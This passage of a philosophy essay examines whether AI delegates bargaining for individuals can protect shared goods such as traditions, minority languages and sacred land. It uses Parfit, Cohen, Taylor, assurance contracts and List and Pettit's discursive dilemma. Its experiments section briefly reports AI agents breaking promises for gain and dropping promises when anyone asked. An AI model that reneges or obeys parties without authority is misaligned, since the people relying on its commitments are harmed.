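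An AI delegate that asked a monk only about his own remaining years would misjudge what he wanted, so it should also ask about his successors. The monk could tell the delegate to refuse any deal that would end the order, and under a unanimity rule his refusal would be enough to block the deal.

The living may still want something different for their successors than the successors would want for themselves. Suppose the order would have admitted another 100 monks over the next century, each of whom would have valued his life there at $1 million. The sale gives the living monks $40 million to spend as they think best and costs the future monks $100 million. Even if delegates report the living monks' wishes correctly, the decision depends on how much weight those monks give their successors' loss. If they give it half the weight of their own gain, they count it as $50 million and refuse the sale,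 but at a quarter of the weight they count it as $25 million and accept.

A value individualist can object to the second outcome, because the people it leaves out are individuals. The obvious remedy is to appoint someone to speak for them, as Wales has done with its commissioner for future generations. That representative would not have to treat the order as having interests of its own.

Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, accepts that people value traditions for Scheffler's reasons but denies that these reasons show that it is rational to value a tradition for its own sake. A family can also give someone a place in time, as can a wider inheritance, such as the foreign writers a novelist counts among her forebears. If Kumar is right, a monk who has stopped valuing his order and finds his place in time through some other inheritance has not made a mistake.

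### Whether anyone would be wronged

A representative of future members would have to know who they are. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that who will exist often depends on the decision being made. For example, if Welsh had died out before they were born, a couple who met in a Welsh-language choir would probably have married other people, and their daughter would not exist. Other children would have been born and grown up speaking only English. If those children's lives were worth living, they could hardly complain that the loss of Welsh had made them worse off, because they would not have existed if Welsh had survived.

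Even when the same child would exist either way, the decision whether to keep a tradition largely determines whether she will value it. A girl in Montreal whose parents bring her up in English may never miss French, while the same girl brought up in French might be horrified at the thought of losing it. Her AI delegate in 2050 would report whichever preference her upbringing had given her, so consulting future members cannot settle whether to keep a tradition.

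Parfit's problem affects the monks less than the Welsh speakers. Monks have no children to succeed them, so the order recruits from other families. A six-year-old boy who would have joined at 25 exists whether or not the monks sell, and the sale may leave him worse off. But it is doubtful that the sale wrongs him. The monks have promised him nothing, and they don't owe him a monastery to join, just as Ana's neighbours don't owe her a conversation.

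Parfit thought that a choice of this kind can lead to a worse outcome without being worse for anyone in particular, if the people who come to exist have worse lives than other people would have had. By this standard, only the quality of the lives matters, so there would be nothing to regret if the monks used the $40 million to found a larger and happier community somewhere else.

### Keeping this one

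Many people would still regret the end of the old order. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. (Cohen was a socialist, and his conservatism is about value rather than party politics.) If a museum could get a slightly better altarpiece by burning the one it has, a curator who cared only about the total amount of beauty would burn it, but Cohen would keep it. A large enough improvement could outweigh this bias.

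Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing something beyond the amount of value in it. A person can value it as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to her. A monk's personal attachment to his order gives him no reason to keep it once the attachment has gone. But the altarpiece is still just as worth keeping when the curator gets bored with it, and the same may be true of the order.

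Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that it can be fully rational to prefer what one already has, though economists usually treat this preference as a mistake. Nebel also argues that a bias towards existing things of value helps explain some convincing parts of ordinary morality. If so, the end of a tradition can be a real loss even when it harms nobody. But this kind of loss is not specific to groups. The altarpiece may belong to one collector, and if he burned it, a visiting historian would have as much reason as any monk to be sorry.

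Alasdair MacIntyre's account depends more on people acting together. In *After Virtue* (1981), he describes an adult who gives a child sweets for playing chess. As long as the child wants only the sweets, the child has every reason to cheat. In time, the child may come to enjoy the particular kinds of skill and imagination that only chess or a similar game offers. MacIntyre calls these goods internal to the practice, and the sweets external to it. The standards of a practice come from earlier practitioners, so a newcomer has to learn from people who may be long dead. In his view, a living tradition is partly a continuing argument about what its goods are.

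MacIntyre (2008), in *What More Needs to Be Said?*, adds that nobody can construct common goods out of individual ones. The practical question in a family or a workplace is "How are we to work together?" rather than "What am I to do?" An AI delegate mostly helps one person decide what to do. But 20 people can discuss among themselves how to work together and then instruct their delegates, as the monks did.

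### French speakers who do not yet exist

The monks let their tradition end, while governments in Quebec have tried to make sure that theirs continues. In his 1992 essay "The Politics of Recognition", Taylor describes laws that kept French speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, made businesses with more than 50 employees operate in French, and banned commercial signs in any other language. (Quebec now allows other languages on most signs if French predominates.)

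Taylor thinks these laws are meant to create future French speakers, so that there will still be a community that wants to use the language. In his view, defending them the way one defends clean air, as protecting a resource that some people may want to use, misses this purpose. He considers the aim legitimate for a liberal society that protects basic rights, such as freedom of religion, and respects people who do not share the aim.

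Habermas replied that individual rights are enough if citizens work out democratically what those rights require in their society. He also rejected the comparison with conserving a species, because a culture continues only if the people who grow up in it are convinced that it is worth carrying on. The state can give them the chance to carry it on, but guaranteeing that they will would take away their freedom to refuse.

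This is a good objection to a guarantee, but it also gives some support to Quebec's schools. A child who learns French at six can switch to English at twenty if she has learned English too, while one who never learned French would need years of study to join the community her parents left. Teaching French therefore keeps both choices open. A rule that keeps children out of English schools their parents would choose is harder to defend on these grounds.

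Appiah (1994), in *Identity, Authenticity, Survival*, argues that people who want their culture to survive want their own descendants to continue it. Canada could not satisfy Quebeckers by paying strangers to carry on their way of life on an island in the South Pacific. The aim therefore depends on particular people who cannot yet agree to it, and Appiah doubts that a government can pursue it while respecting their autonomy.

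*The Ethics of Individuality*, a chapter of Appiah's later book on identity, shows how passing on a tradition can go wrong. James Mill had his son John Stuart learning Greek at three and trained him to carry on the work of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. At 20, John Stuart realised that achieving all his aims would not make him happy, and he fell into a depression. Appiah describes him as conscripted into someone else's plan. Yet the same education helped him to become one of the great defenders of individual freedom, and no parent can avoid shaping a child. The objection to such conscription applies most strongly to parents and governments that make a tradition hard to leave.

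Part of the dispute is over what a claim to a culture's survival would cover. *Cultural Success* notes that people attached to a culture generally want it to flourish, and distinguishes rights that serve that aim from a right to success itself. Marmor objects to claims to a culture itself, as opposed to claims to the conditions it needs. His objection applies only to a right to success.

KPU's *The Canadian School of Thought* quotes the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka as defining a culture as "an intergenerational community". Kymlicka would protect less than Taylor would. In *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989), he separates a culture's existence from its character at a given time. During the Quiet Revolution of the 1960s, Quebec's French speakers took control of schools and hospitals from the Catholic Church, and many stopped going to Mass. Their culture continued to exist, though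 its character changed enormously. Kymlicka thinks people need a culture to have meaningful choices, so its existence deserves protection, but its members should be free to change its character. The line between existence and character is not always clear. Most people in Ireland now speak English as their first language, which could be described as the end of one culture or as a change in a culture that still exists.

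Jeremy Waldron denies that people need a single culture. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* he takes the novelist Salman Rushdie's picture of a mixed modern self as his model and warns that real communities "do not come ready-packaged". His cosmopolitan might live in San Francisco, have Irish ancestors, eat Chinese food and listen to Italian opera. Appiah, quoted by Stanford CIS (2006), also takes up Rushdie's defence of mixture as "how newness enters the world". Kumar reports Scheffler's reply that cosmopolitans overlook how "oldness leaves the world". Waldron's San Franciscan can enjoy Verdi because other people spend years learning to sing his operas. If everyone only sampled traditions, some would soon die out.

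### When every monk accepts

None of these writers on cultural survival has much reason to stop the monks from selling. For Habermas, the order ends because it no longer convinces its own members. Appiah's worry about children hardly applies, since the monks joined as adults. Kymlicka would probably see a change in the character of the surrounding culture, much like the emptying of Quebec's convents, and Waldron would expect people to find silence and plainchant elsewhere. Even Taylor's argument gives little support for saving the order, because he defended an aim that living Quebeckers shared, and no living monk wants to keep the order going.

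Burke would have objected more strongly. *Edmund Burke and the Monasteries of France* (2005) describes about ten pages of his attack on the Revolution, where he deplores both the destruction of the monasteries and the seizure of their property, and argues for reforming the monasteries instead. Burke rejected the claim that churchmen as a body were "fictitious persons" whom the state could abolish, because real men had planned their lives around their profession. That defence does not apply when the monks themselves agree to leave. He also valued the monasteries for their learning, beauty and farming, which benefit living outsiders. A scholar who uses the monks' library or a villager who rents their fields could have an AI delegate too, and try to outbid the hotel company.

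For MacIntyre, it matters why the monks accepted the offer. He thinks that people who seek God as their common good do so through charity and a shared life of prayer, and no monk can take a twentieth of that life away with him. Yet if the monks concluded that feeding the poor was a better use of their inheritance than keeping up the monastery, they were applying one of their order's own standards. If the size of the offer persuaded them, they let an external good decide, like the child who plays for sweets. The delegates' acceptances would look the same in both cases.

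That leaves the opportunity of men who might have joined, whatever the present monks owed to the dead, and the existence of this particular order, whose end Cohen would count as a loss even if a better one replaced it. No delegate had instructions to protect any of these, but a group agent would not have protected them either. If the monks had bargained through their chapter, the assembly that makes a monastery's decisions, the same 20 men would have voted to accept. The argument from time is therefore a reason to limit what living members may sell, or to give someone else a say, whether they bargain through individual delegates or as a group.

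Under the Catholic Church's Code of Canon Law, only the Holy See can suppress a religious order, and it also decides what happens to the order's property. Twenty monks could not complete the sale by themselves. But the officials who decide are also living people, and they may approve the sale.

Anyone who claimed to speak for the dead would also find that successors disagree about what their predecessors stood for. The Franciscans quarrelled for centuries over how poor Francis had meant them to be, and split into separate orders that each claimed to follow him. Ruben, in *Traditions and True Successors*, asks whether such disputes have any rational solution. A representative who had to choose between the factions would be taking a side in the dispute.

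The living can also misjudge whether a tradition has a future. Between 1538 and 1540 the monks of England's larger monasteries signed their houses over to Henry VIII, mostly in return for pensions and often under threat. Queen Mary revived Westminster Abbey as a monastery, and Elizabeth I closed it again in 1559. In 1607 Sigebert Buckley, the last surviving monk of Westminster, received two younger English monks into his community. English Benedictines still trace their descent from the medieval monks through him. They could have lived by the same rule without that link, as Kumar might point out. But if Buckley had accepted a pension in 1559 on condition that he never admit anyone, he would have given up the link before anyone knew that later monks would want it.

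## Whether individual delegates can protect a shared good by conditional agreements

Unlike the 20 monks, who all preferred to sell, the ten speakers would have been better off keeping their language. They lost it because the company could deal with each of them separately. The speakers' AI delegates might be able to prevent this by making promises to one another, without any group agent.

Suppose each delegate promises, "I will not sell unless all of us agree to sell", and the promise takes effect once all ten have made it. The company can no longer tell Boris that Ada is leaving anyway, because Ada cannot sell without his agreement. Anyone who refuses an offer still has nine people to talk to, so each speaker will want at least 18. Buying out all ten now costs the company 180 instead of 90, which is more than the 120 it would gain, so it gives up.

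The delegates have to make this pact before the company makes its offers, because it binds nobody until all ten have signed. Until then, the company can pay Ada slightly more than 18 to stay out and then buy out the other nine as before. A lower threshold makes the pact harder to block. Suppose it takes effect when seven speakers have signed, and commits those seven to sell together or not at all. The company could buy out the other three for 18, 16 and 14, but each of the seven would still have six people to talk to and would want 12. The company would have to pay 48 + 84 = 132 in total, still more than it would gain. To block the pact, the company would have to win over four speakers before the rest signed, and delegates can sign within seconds.

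### Pledges that depend on other pledges

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds people only if enough of them make it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the crowdfunding site Kickstarter as an example, and suggests that AI agents could use similar contracts to pay for public goods or to give up risky activities as long as others do the same.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a river to explain how such contracts work. Each resident gains 900 if everyone helps to build the dike, and 950 if everyone helps except her. If she works while the others stay at home, she loses 100 in wasted effort. The mayor can remove this risk by starting work only if enough people turn up. If the mayor starts only when everyone turns up, nobody can free-ride either.

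But the town may still flood. A resident who expects one neighbour to stay at home has no reason to walk to the town hall, and if the neighbour expects the same of her, neither will go. A summary in *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers* attributes the failure of most crowdfunding campaigns to this weakness.

Under Tabarrok's solution, an entrepreneur pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a public good is worth $100 to each person, and each pledges $80. A person who signs gains $20 if everyone else signs, and collects the bonus if anyone refuses. She does better by signing in both cases, so she doesn't need to trust her neighbours. A 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that such contracts increased the supply of public goods.

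An assurance contract could also save a language that is dying without a buyer. In the earlier example, the speaker with the best opportunity elsewhere, worth 19, gained 1 by leaving, but her departure led all the others to leave. If the other nine each pledged to pay her 0.2 on condition that she stayed, she would receive 1.8, which is more than she would gain by leaving. Neither she nor anyone else would then have a reason to leave, and the speakers would keep a language worth 180.

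This works only if they know who is about to leave. Otherwise, a speaker whose opportunity is worth 17 could claim it is worth 19 and ask for a payment too.

### Krier's bargaining club

Homeowners may also exaggerate when deciding what to charge a developer. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately tells the club's software the smallest payment she would accept. The software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the developer accepts, every owner receives the same payment. Krier argues that owners will answer honestly because exaggerating could prevent a deal and would not raise their own payment.

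Suppose Dan would accept $10,000, Elsa $20,000 and Farid $60,000, and the developer would pay up to $150,000. Their minimums add up to $90,000, so the sale could leave everyone better off. But a common price has to be at least $60,000 to satisfy Farid, and three payments of $60,000 come to $180,000, which is more than the developer will pay, so the sale fails.

Farid also has a reason to exaggerate, because his answer sets the price. If he thought the developer would pay $240,000, he could ask for $80,000 and get it. Dan could do the same by naming a figure above Farid's. Krier's argument would work better if the developer needed only ten houses out of fifty. The club could then set the price at the lowest figure named by an owner who was not selling, so no seller's answer would affect what she was paid. When the buyer needs everyone's consent, as with a shared good, there is no non-selling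 owner whose figure could set the price.

The club could divide the money differently. The table shows three methods, in thousands of dollars.

| Owner | Minimum | Common price | Minimum plus an equal share of the gain | What remains of 150 after the others' minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 10 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Elsa | 20 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Farid | 60 | 60 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 90 | 180 | 150 | 270 |

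Sharing the gain equally costs exactly what the developer would pay, but it rewards owners for exaggerating their minimums. If Dan claimed a minimum of $40,000, he would get $50,000 instead of $30,000. Under the method in the last column, as under the Groves-Clarke mechanism, owners lose nothing by being honest, because each owner's payment depends only on what the others say. But this method costs $270,000, so someone else would have to provide the other $120,000.

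Krier would discourage inflated claims by charging a regular fee proportional to the price an owner names. At 1% a year, an owner who asked for $10 million would pay $100,000 annually. But owners who named their price sincerely would pay the fee too, and believers who would refuse any sum for their mountain would owe an unlimited amount. Krier also wants coalitions that block a project to compensate outsiders for what they lose. If an English-only plant would have paid higher wages, the ten speakers who kept their own language might owe its workers money.

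The club's software assumes that each person has a single minimum, but a speaker's minimum depends on who else stays. An all-or-nothing sale avoids the problem, since the only alternative is that everyone stays. But if the company wants only some speakers to leave, Ada's delegate needs a figure for every group that might remain, and nine people can form 512 such groups, counting the empty one. A simple formula, such as 2 for each remaining speaker, would supply all these figures, but it would value every neighbour equally, and people care more about some neighbours than others.

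### Why large groups fail to agree

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. They assume that each person alone knows what a yes is worth to her, and that her value gives no clue to anyone else's. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group says yes when it should falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, everyone knows that yes is the right answer, yet the probability of agreement falls to zero.

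A small group can do better. Suppose a developer would pay a total of $14,000 to put up a building, and each of two owners is equally likely to need $10,000 or nothing to accept it. An owner who asks for $10,000 gets it if the sale goes through, and owners who ask for nothing split the rest equally. If an owner who needs nothing says so, she gets $7,000 when the other owner also needs nothing and $4,000 when he needs $10,000, for an average of $5,500. If she claims to need $10,000, she gets it half the time, but the sale fails the other half because both owners ask for $10,000. She then averages $5,000, so she does better by being honest.

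Now suppose there are 100 such owners and the developer would pay $700,000. About 50 really need $10,000, which leaves $200,000 for the other 50, or $4,000 each. Any one of those 50 could get $10,000 by lying, with almost no risk to the sale. If they all lie, the 100 owners' claims total $1 million and the developer leaves. The theorem implies that no other way of dividing the money would solve the problem as the group grows, unless someone outside the group pays.

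The difficulty of getting everyone to agree can protect or harm a shared good, depending on what the group has to agree to. If 1,000 believers own a mountain and nobody can buy it unless they all consent, the difficulty protects the mountain, though it may also block a sale they would all have welcomed. If they instead have to raise the money to buy the mountain, the same difficulty makes them likely to lose it. Similarly, it can help speakers of a language when a company wants to buy them out, but it hurts them when they need to pay a teacher.

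Tabarrok's bonus does less to raise money when people's values are private. If each person's value could be anything from zero to $1, and the entrepreneur sets the terms that bring in the most money, a large group gets the good only about half the time, even if it costs nothing to supply. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* shows that the entrepreneur's profit grows with the square root of the group's size, not in proportion to it as Tabarrok thought. The contract raises about $2 on average from 100 people who value the good at about $50 in total, and about $20 from 10,000 people who value it at about $5,000. People sign mainly because their own signature might be decisive, which becomes less likely as the group grows.

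An all-or-nothing contract makes every signature decisive, but it fails if even one reply is lost, a problem Segal warned about. If each reply has a 1% chance of being lost, the chance that every reply arrives is 90% for ten people, 37% for 100, and close to zero for 1,000. If the organiser requires fewer signatures to allow for this, each one is less likely to be decisive, and people again have little reason to sign.

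### What delegates could change

Delegates could lose fewer messages than people do and keep trying until everyone had answered. They might also leave less information private. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes research on programs that read one another's code before acting, and on agents that disclose private information on certain conditions, which can sustain efficient agreements. Dan's delegate could show the other delegates his true minimum if they showed theirs.

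However, the delegate can reveal only what it knows, and Dan can lie to it. A delegate that had worked out the least he would accept from years of conversation would be harder to fool, but he might not want it to share what it had learned. If the developer found out that Dan would accept $10,000, it would have no reason to offer him more.

Delegates might also make promises more credible. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a scheme by the economist Ehud Kalai and others in which each party commits to an action that depends on the others' commitments. The speakers' pact has this form. The scheme requires the parties to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Even complete openness can produce unstable results, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*.

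A buyer can use the same technology. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that credible commitments also make extortion easier. The ten speakers might not believe a manager who threatened to buy out the others if one of them refused to pay, because she could change her mind, but they would have to believe the same threat if it were built into software that nobody could stop.

### Experiments with AI delegates

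Promises alone do not seem to bind current AI agents reliably. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested leading models in six games. Each agent saw public announcements of what everyone, including itself, would do, then chose its action in private. The models readily broke their promises when they could gain by it. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the experiment did not test promises the models had chosen to make.

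Enforcement helps a great deal. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games that tempt players to exploit one another. In one, each of three players gets 1.5 if all of them contribute to a public good and 1 if none does. If only one holds back, that player gets 2 and the others get 1 each. When any of the four games was played only once, the models consistently did not cooperate. Enforceable contracts and mediators were the most effective remedies. A mediator is a program that players can choose to let act for them. It follows a published plan that depends on which players have signed up. In the public-good game, it could contribute for all three players if they all signed up, and otherwise hold back for those who had. The speakers' delegates could use a mediator to carry out their pact.

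Agents that can veto a bad deal may still fail to propose a good one. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), one model played representatives of three groups. One representative made a single offer, and all three voted on it. GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, twice under each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each made one group worse off. When an offer needed all three votes, only two of 24 passed, and both benefited everyone.

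Ali then ran 60 games with a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in which any deal had to be unanimous. In each game, the representative whose group would lose under the proposer's favourite plan first asked for a plan that would help all three groups. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second representative voted it down.

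The groups reached a deal that benefited everyone in only 6 of the 60 games. When Ali replayed the games and showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Two of the four plans in every game helped everyone, so a proposer who chose at random would have done about as well. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (Bond and Eraslan, 2007) argued that unanimity often benefits voters because it gives the proposer a reason to make a better offer. Ali's proposers had that reason but often didn't act on it. A veto would have protected a language from a bad sale, but the groups might still have failed to agree to pay for a school.

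*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied delegates that acted for real people. In groups of three, 243 participants traded coloured chips, which each person valued differently. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own plans, or a delegate that acted without asking. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

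In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 54% of the possible gains from trade. Access to delegates raised this by about 8 percentage points, while advisers and coaches made no clear difference. The gain from delegates was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. Only 19% of participants said they would choose the delegate for another game, against 44% for the adviser, often because they wanted to stay in control. A pact among delegates would require people to give up some of that control, perhaps for years.

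The AI failed to respond to seven of 2,519 requests, even after retrying. At that rate, 1,000 delegates would all answer a single call for signatures only about 6% of the time. An organiser could call again, so this is a smaller obstacle than private information. Both Ali and Zhu's team used models well behind the best now available, and newer ones may propose better deals. But no group in these experiments had more than three members, and the problem Mailath and Postlewaite identified grows with the size of the group. The participants also traded chips that belonged to one person at a time, so the results are weak evidence about a good that people can only have together.

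### What the promises leave open

Suppose the ten speakers make their pact, and 30 years later three have died and five children have learned the language. Under the pact, nobody may sell unless "all of us" agree, but it is unclear whether "us" includes the children. A company can buy the children out one at a time if they are excluded, but including them binds them to a promise they never made. New speakers could sign for themselves as adults, but the pact cannot oblige them to. Under Morauta's conditional rights, those who refused could speak the language with anyone willing, and could also stop speaking it.

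Agreements can also leave out people who are already affected. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers giving each worker an AI agent to bargain with her employer over automation. One firm's automation harms other firms through the market for their products, so a deal between a firm and its own workers does not address that harm. The firms could bargain with one another, but the paper argues that an agreement among so many firms would not hold.

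The delegates can't foresee every case their pact will need to cover. Clara, for example, may need to move to a distant city for medical treatment, with no company paying her to go. The language can still die from departures like hers if the pact covers only sales, but a pact that covers all departures could stop her from getting treatment unless the other nine agree. The delegates could add an exception for illness and later find that they need others for marriage, war or a flood.

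The parties also have to know what counts as keeping the promise. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of AI agents negotiate contracts before crossing a board of coloured squares using chips they could trade. When each agent needed the other's chips to finish, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a contract in computer code that listed the squares each would supply chips for, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language that another model interpreted. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but agents with the ordinary-language contract made fewer of the extra trades they still needed.

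A promise to keep a language alive is much harder to put into code than a promise about squares on a board. It's unclear whether Ada breaks the promise by speaking English to her grandson, or whether a school that teaches the language for an hour a week does enough to keep it. If each delegate relies on its own person's interpretation, ten speakers may each agree to a different pact.

Somebody must also be able to release people from their promises. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models dropped a promise when anyone told them to, while smaller ones kept it even after the person they had promised released them. Its remedy was to give agents a rule about who may release a promise and a record of who has done so. Under the speakers' pact, Clara's delegate would need to know that Ada's permission alone does not release Clara. Whoever maintains the record has power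 over the pact, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that the people who run such arrangements may pursue their own interests.

### When promises become a group agent

The speakers' original pact is not a group agent, because it gives each person a veto and produces no collective view about what would be good for the language. Krier's club is not a group agent either, because its software only combines prices. The mediator in *CoopEval* comes closer because it acts for several players at once, but its published plan already determines what it will do in every case.

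Suppose the ten speakers appoint three of themselves to decide disputed cases by majority vote. This panel may still only be a way to enforce the pact. Two companies can ask an arbitrator what their contract means without becoming one agent, and the panel does the same job if it considers only what the speakers promised.

If the panel may also admit new members, alter the promises and spend a common fund, it could decide that a radio station would help the language more than a school, although no promise mentions either and four of the ten speakers disagree. It would then be forming aims by a settled procedure and acting on them, as a group agent does, even if the speakers had only meant to make their promises work.

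## What a group agent adds and what it takes to form one

Once the speakers' panel could alter the promises and spend a common fund, it came close to what the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call a group agent. Their examples include firms, churches, trade unions and states. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* gives three conditions for any agent. It must have beliefs about how things are, or internal states that work like beliefs, it must have goals, and it must be able to act on its beliefs to pursue those goals. A man who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to fetch it meets all three.

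People often act together without forming a group agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) imagines strangers on a beach who link arms in a chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and a plan, but nothing about their organisation determines what the group would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead. A church or a club, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do in situations its founders never thought of. The ten speakers' original pact is like the chain on the beach because it settles only what they will do about one kind of offer.

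Pettit adds that members have to go along with the group knowingly, by playing their own parts and letting others play theirs, though they need not do so gladly. A worker who took a job because the alternative was starvation still helps make up the firm. A group can therefore be an agent without any good claim to its members' loyalty, or any authority over the things they care about.

List thinks group agents are real because economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals to them. This argument is about explanation rather than value, so a value individualist such as Hartney can accept it.

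### Three members and a hilltop

Suppose a community of three owns a hilltop, and a telephone company asks to lease it for a mast. The members agree to refuse if the hilltop is sacred and the mast would harm it, and to accept otherwise, but they disagree about the facts.

| | Is the hilltop sacred? | Would the mast harm it? | Refuse the lease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugo | Yes | No | No |
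| Iris | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. But if the community adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the hilltop is sacred, that the mast would harm it and that the lease should go ahead, which breaks its own rule.

Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit (2002) use one of their examples in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two of three judges find that the contract was valid and two find that he broke it, but only one finds both, so two would let him off.

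A group can have a majority for every reason behind a decision and still vote against the decision. List and Pettit describe three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will vote for the guard only if they think the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so every point has a two-to-one majority in its favour, yet all three vote against the guard.

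The dilemma matters for AI delegates because the outcome can depend on how the company's agent questions the three members' delegates. If it asks each delegate for a verdict, two accept and the company gets the lease by majority rule. If it asks about the hilltop and the mast separately and applies the community's rule to the answers, the result is a refusal. The delegates report their people's views correctly in both cases, but somebody still has to decide which set of answers counts as the community's view.

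### The impossibility theorem and the ways round it

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They looked for a rule that would always give a group a view on every question, without contradictions, and with the group accepting whatever follows from its views. They also wanted the rule to meet three conditions:

1. It works for any combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent (universal domain).
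2. It treats members equally, so the result stays the same if two of them swap views (anonymity).
3. It treats claims equally, so two claims with the same supporters get the same verdict (systematicity).

No such rule exists for a group of two or more people judging two separate claims and their combination.

The hilltop illustrates the proof. Consider the claims that the hilltop is sacred, that the mast would harm it, and that the first two claims are not both true. Each claim has exactly two supporters, so a rule that treats members and claims equally must accept all three or reject all three. If the rule accepts them, the community contradicts itself. If the rule rejects them, the community denies that the hilltop is sacred and denies that the mast would harm it, yet must also hold that both are true.

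Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit admit that it is somewhat controversial. It isn't obvious why a community should treat a judgement about what is sacred in the same way as a judgement about what to do. But any group that wants consistent views has to give up at least one of the conditions.

The community could give up the demand that the rule work for every combination of views, and hope that discussion brings members closer together, though it sometimes drives people further apart. Members need not agree on everything, as long as they could stand in a row so that, for each claim, everyone who accepts it is to one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of members, majority voting then gives the community the views of whoever stands in the middle. Greta, Hugo and Iris cannot form such a row. They could if Iris came to think the hilltop sacred,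 and the community would then refuse the lease. They could also do so if Greta came to think the mast harmless, and the community would then accept it.

A community can instead stop treating its members equally and let an elder decide, perhaps only when the votes clash. Or it can stop treating all claims equally, vote only on the reasons, and let the verdict follow from them. In this case it would refuse the lease. This approach works if everyone agrees which claims are the reasons. But Hugo might be surer that the community should take the company's money than he is of anything about masts, and might want to reason from that claim instead.

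The remaining option is for the community to have no view on some questions. With three claims to vote on, it can avoid contradiction by adopting only those that more than two-thirds of its members support. Fewer than a third would then reject each adopted claim, so at least one member would accept all of them, and a consistent person's views don't contradict each other. No claim gets more than two-thirds support from Greta, Hugo and Iris, so their community would have no view on any of them. That protects the hilltop if the company needs the community's consent, but not if the company can build unless the community objects.

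Pettit suggests a practical procedure that combines several of these ideas. The members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against their earlier votes. If the votes conflict, they discuss which one to change. Greta, Hugo and Iris might decide to refuse the lease after all, or conclude that the mast would do no harm. Until somebody changes their mind, any consistent position the group adopts will include something that most of them reject, which is why Pettit says that a group agent has a mind of its own.

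This independence comes entirely from members' judgements and a rule for combining them. The members' AI delegates could run the same procedure by voting on the reasons, looking for clashes and asking their people to think again. If they did this for every offer and acted on the results, the delegates and their people would together make up a group agent, and nobody would need to build a separate one.

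### What promises cannot do

Suppose the community refuses the mast. The next year a farmer wants to graze goats on the hilltop, and the year after that the local council proposes a footpath. If the members have promised not to lease unless everyone agrees, they know how many signatures they need, but not whether goats or walkers would harm a sacred place. A group agent can decide what counts as harm there and apply that standard to each new request. The ten speakers need something similar to judge whether an hour of school lessons a week is enough to keep their language alive.

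Later decisions also have to fit earlier ones. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may well say no, although a majority supported both earlier decisions. If a community decided what to allow on the hilltop this way, its reasons for refusing the mast could contradict its reasons for allowing the footpath, and a company's lawyers could use the contradiction against it.

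A group agent can also give outsiders firmer assurances. If Hugo says he intends to support the lease and then opposes it, he can say he misread his own mind or has since changed it. Pettit argues that a group cannot claim to have misread its mind, because its authorised spokesperson's announcement creates the intention, and there was no earlier one to misread. The group can also rule out the excuse of a change of mind by pledging to act in a certain way, if it has enough to gain from keeping its word. An AI delegate that works out what Hugo wants from conversations with him is only reporting, and it can be wrong, as the agents in Anthropic's book-swapping trial often were.

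The community's pledge can outlast the people who made it. Five children joined the ten speakers after the pact, and it was unclear whether the pact covered them. When someone joins a church or a council, its existing agreements remain in force, because the body made them and the body still exists. The newcomers may vote to change the policy, but until they do, a company can rely on it. (Whether they should also have to respect the wishes of dead or future members is a separate matter.)

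But a single representative can also help a buyer. A company that wanted to end the speakers' language would need to win over two members of a three-person panel instead of ten speakers. A buyer can also choose whom to treat as the group's representative, as the United States did in 1835 when it signed the Treaty of New Echota with a small faction of Cherokee. The treaty gave up the nation's land in the east. The elected Cherokee government rejected it, but the Senate ratified it by a single vote and the army later forced the Cherokee out.

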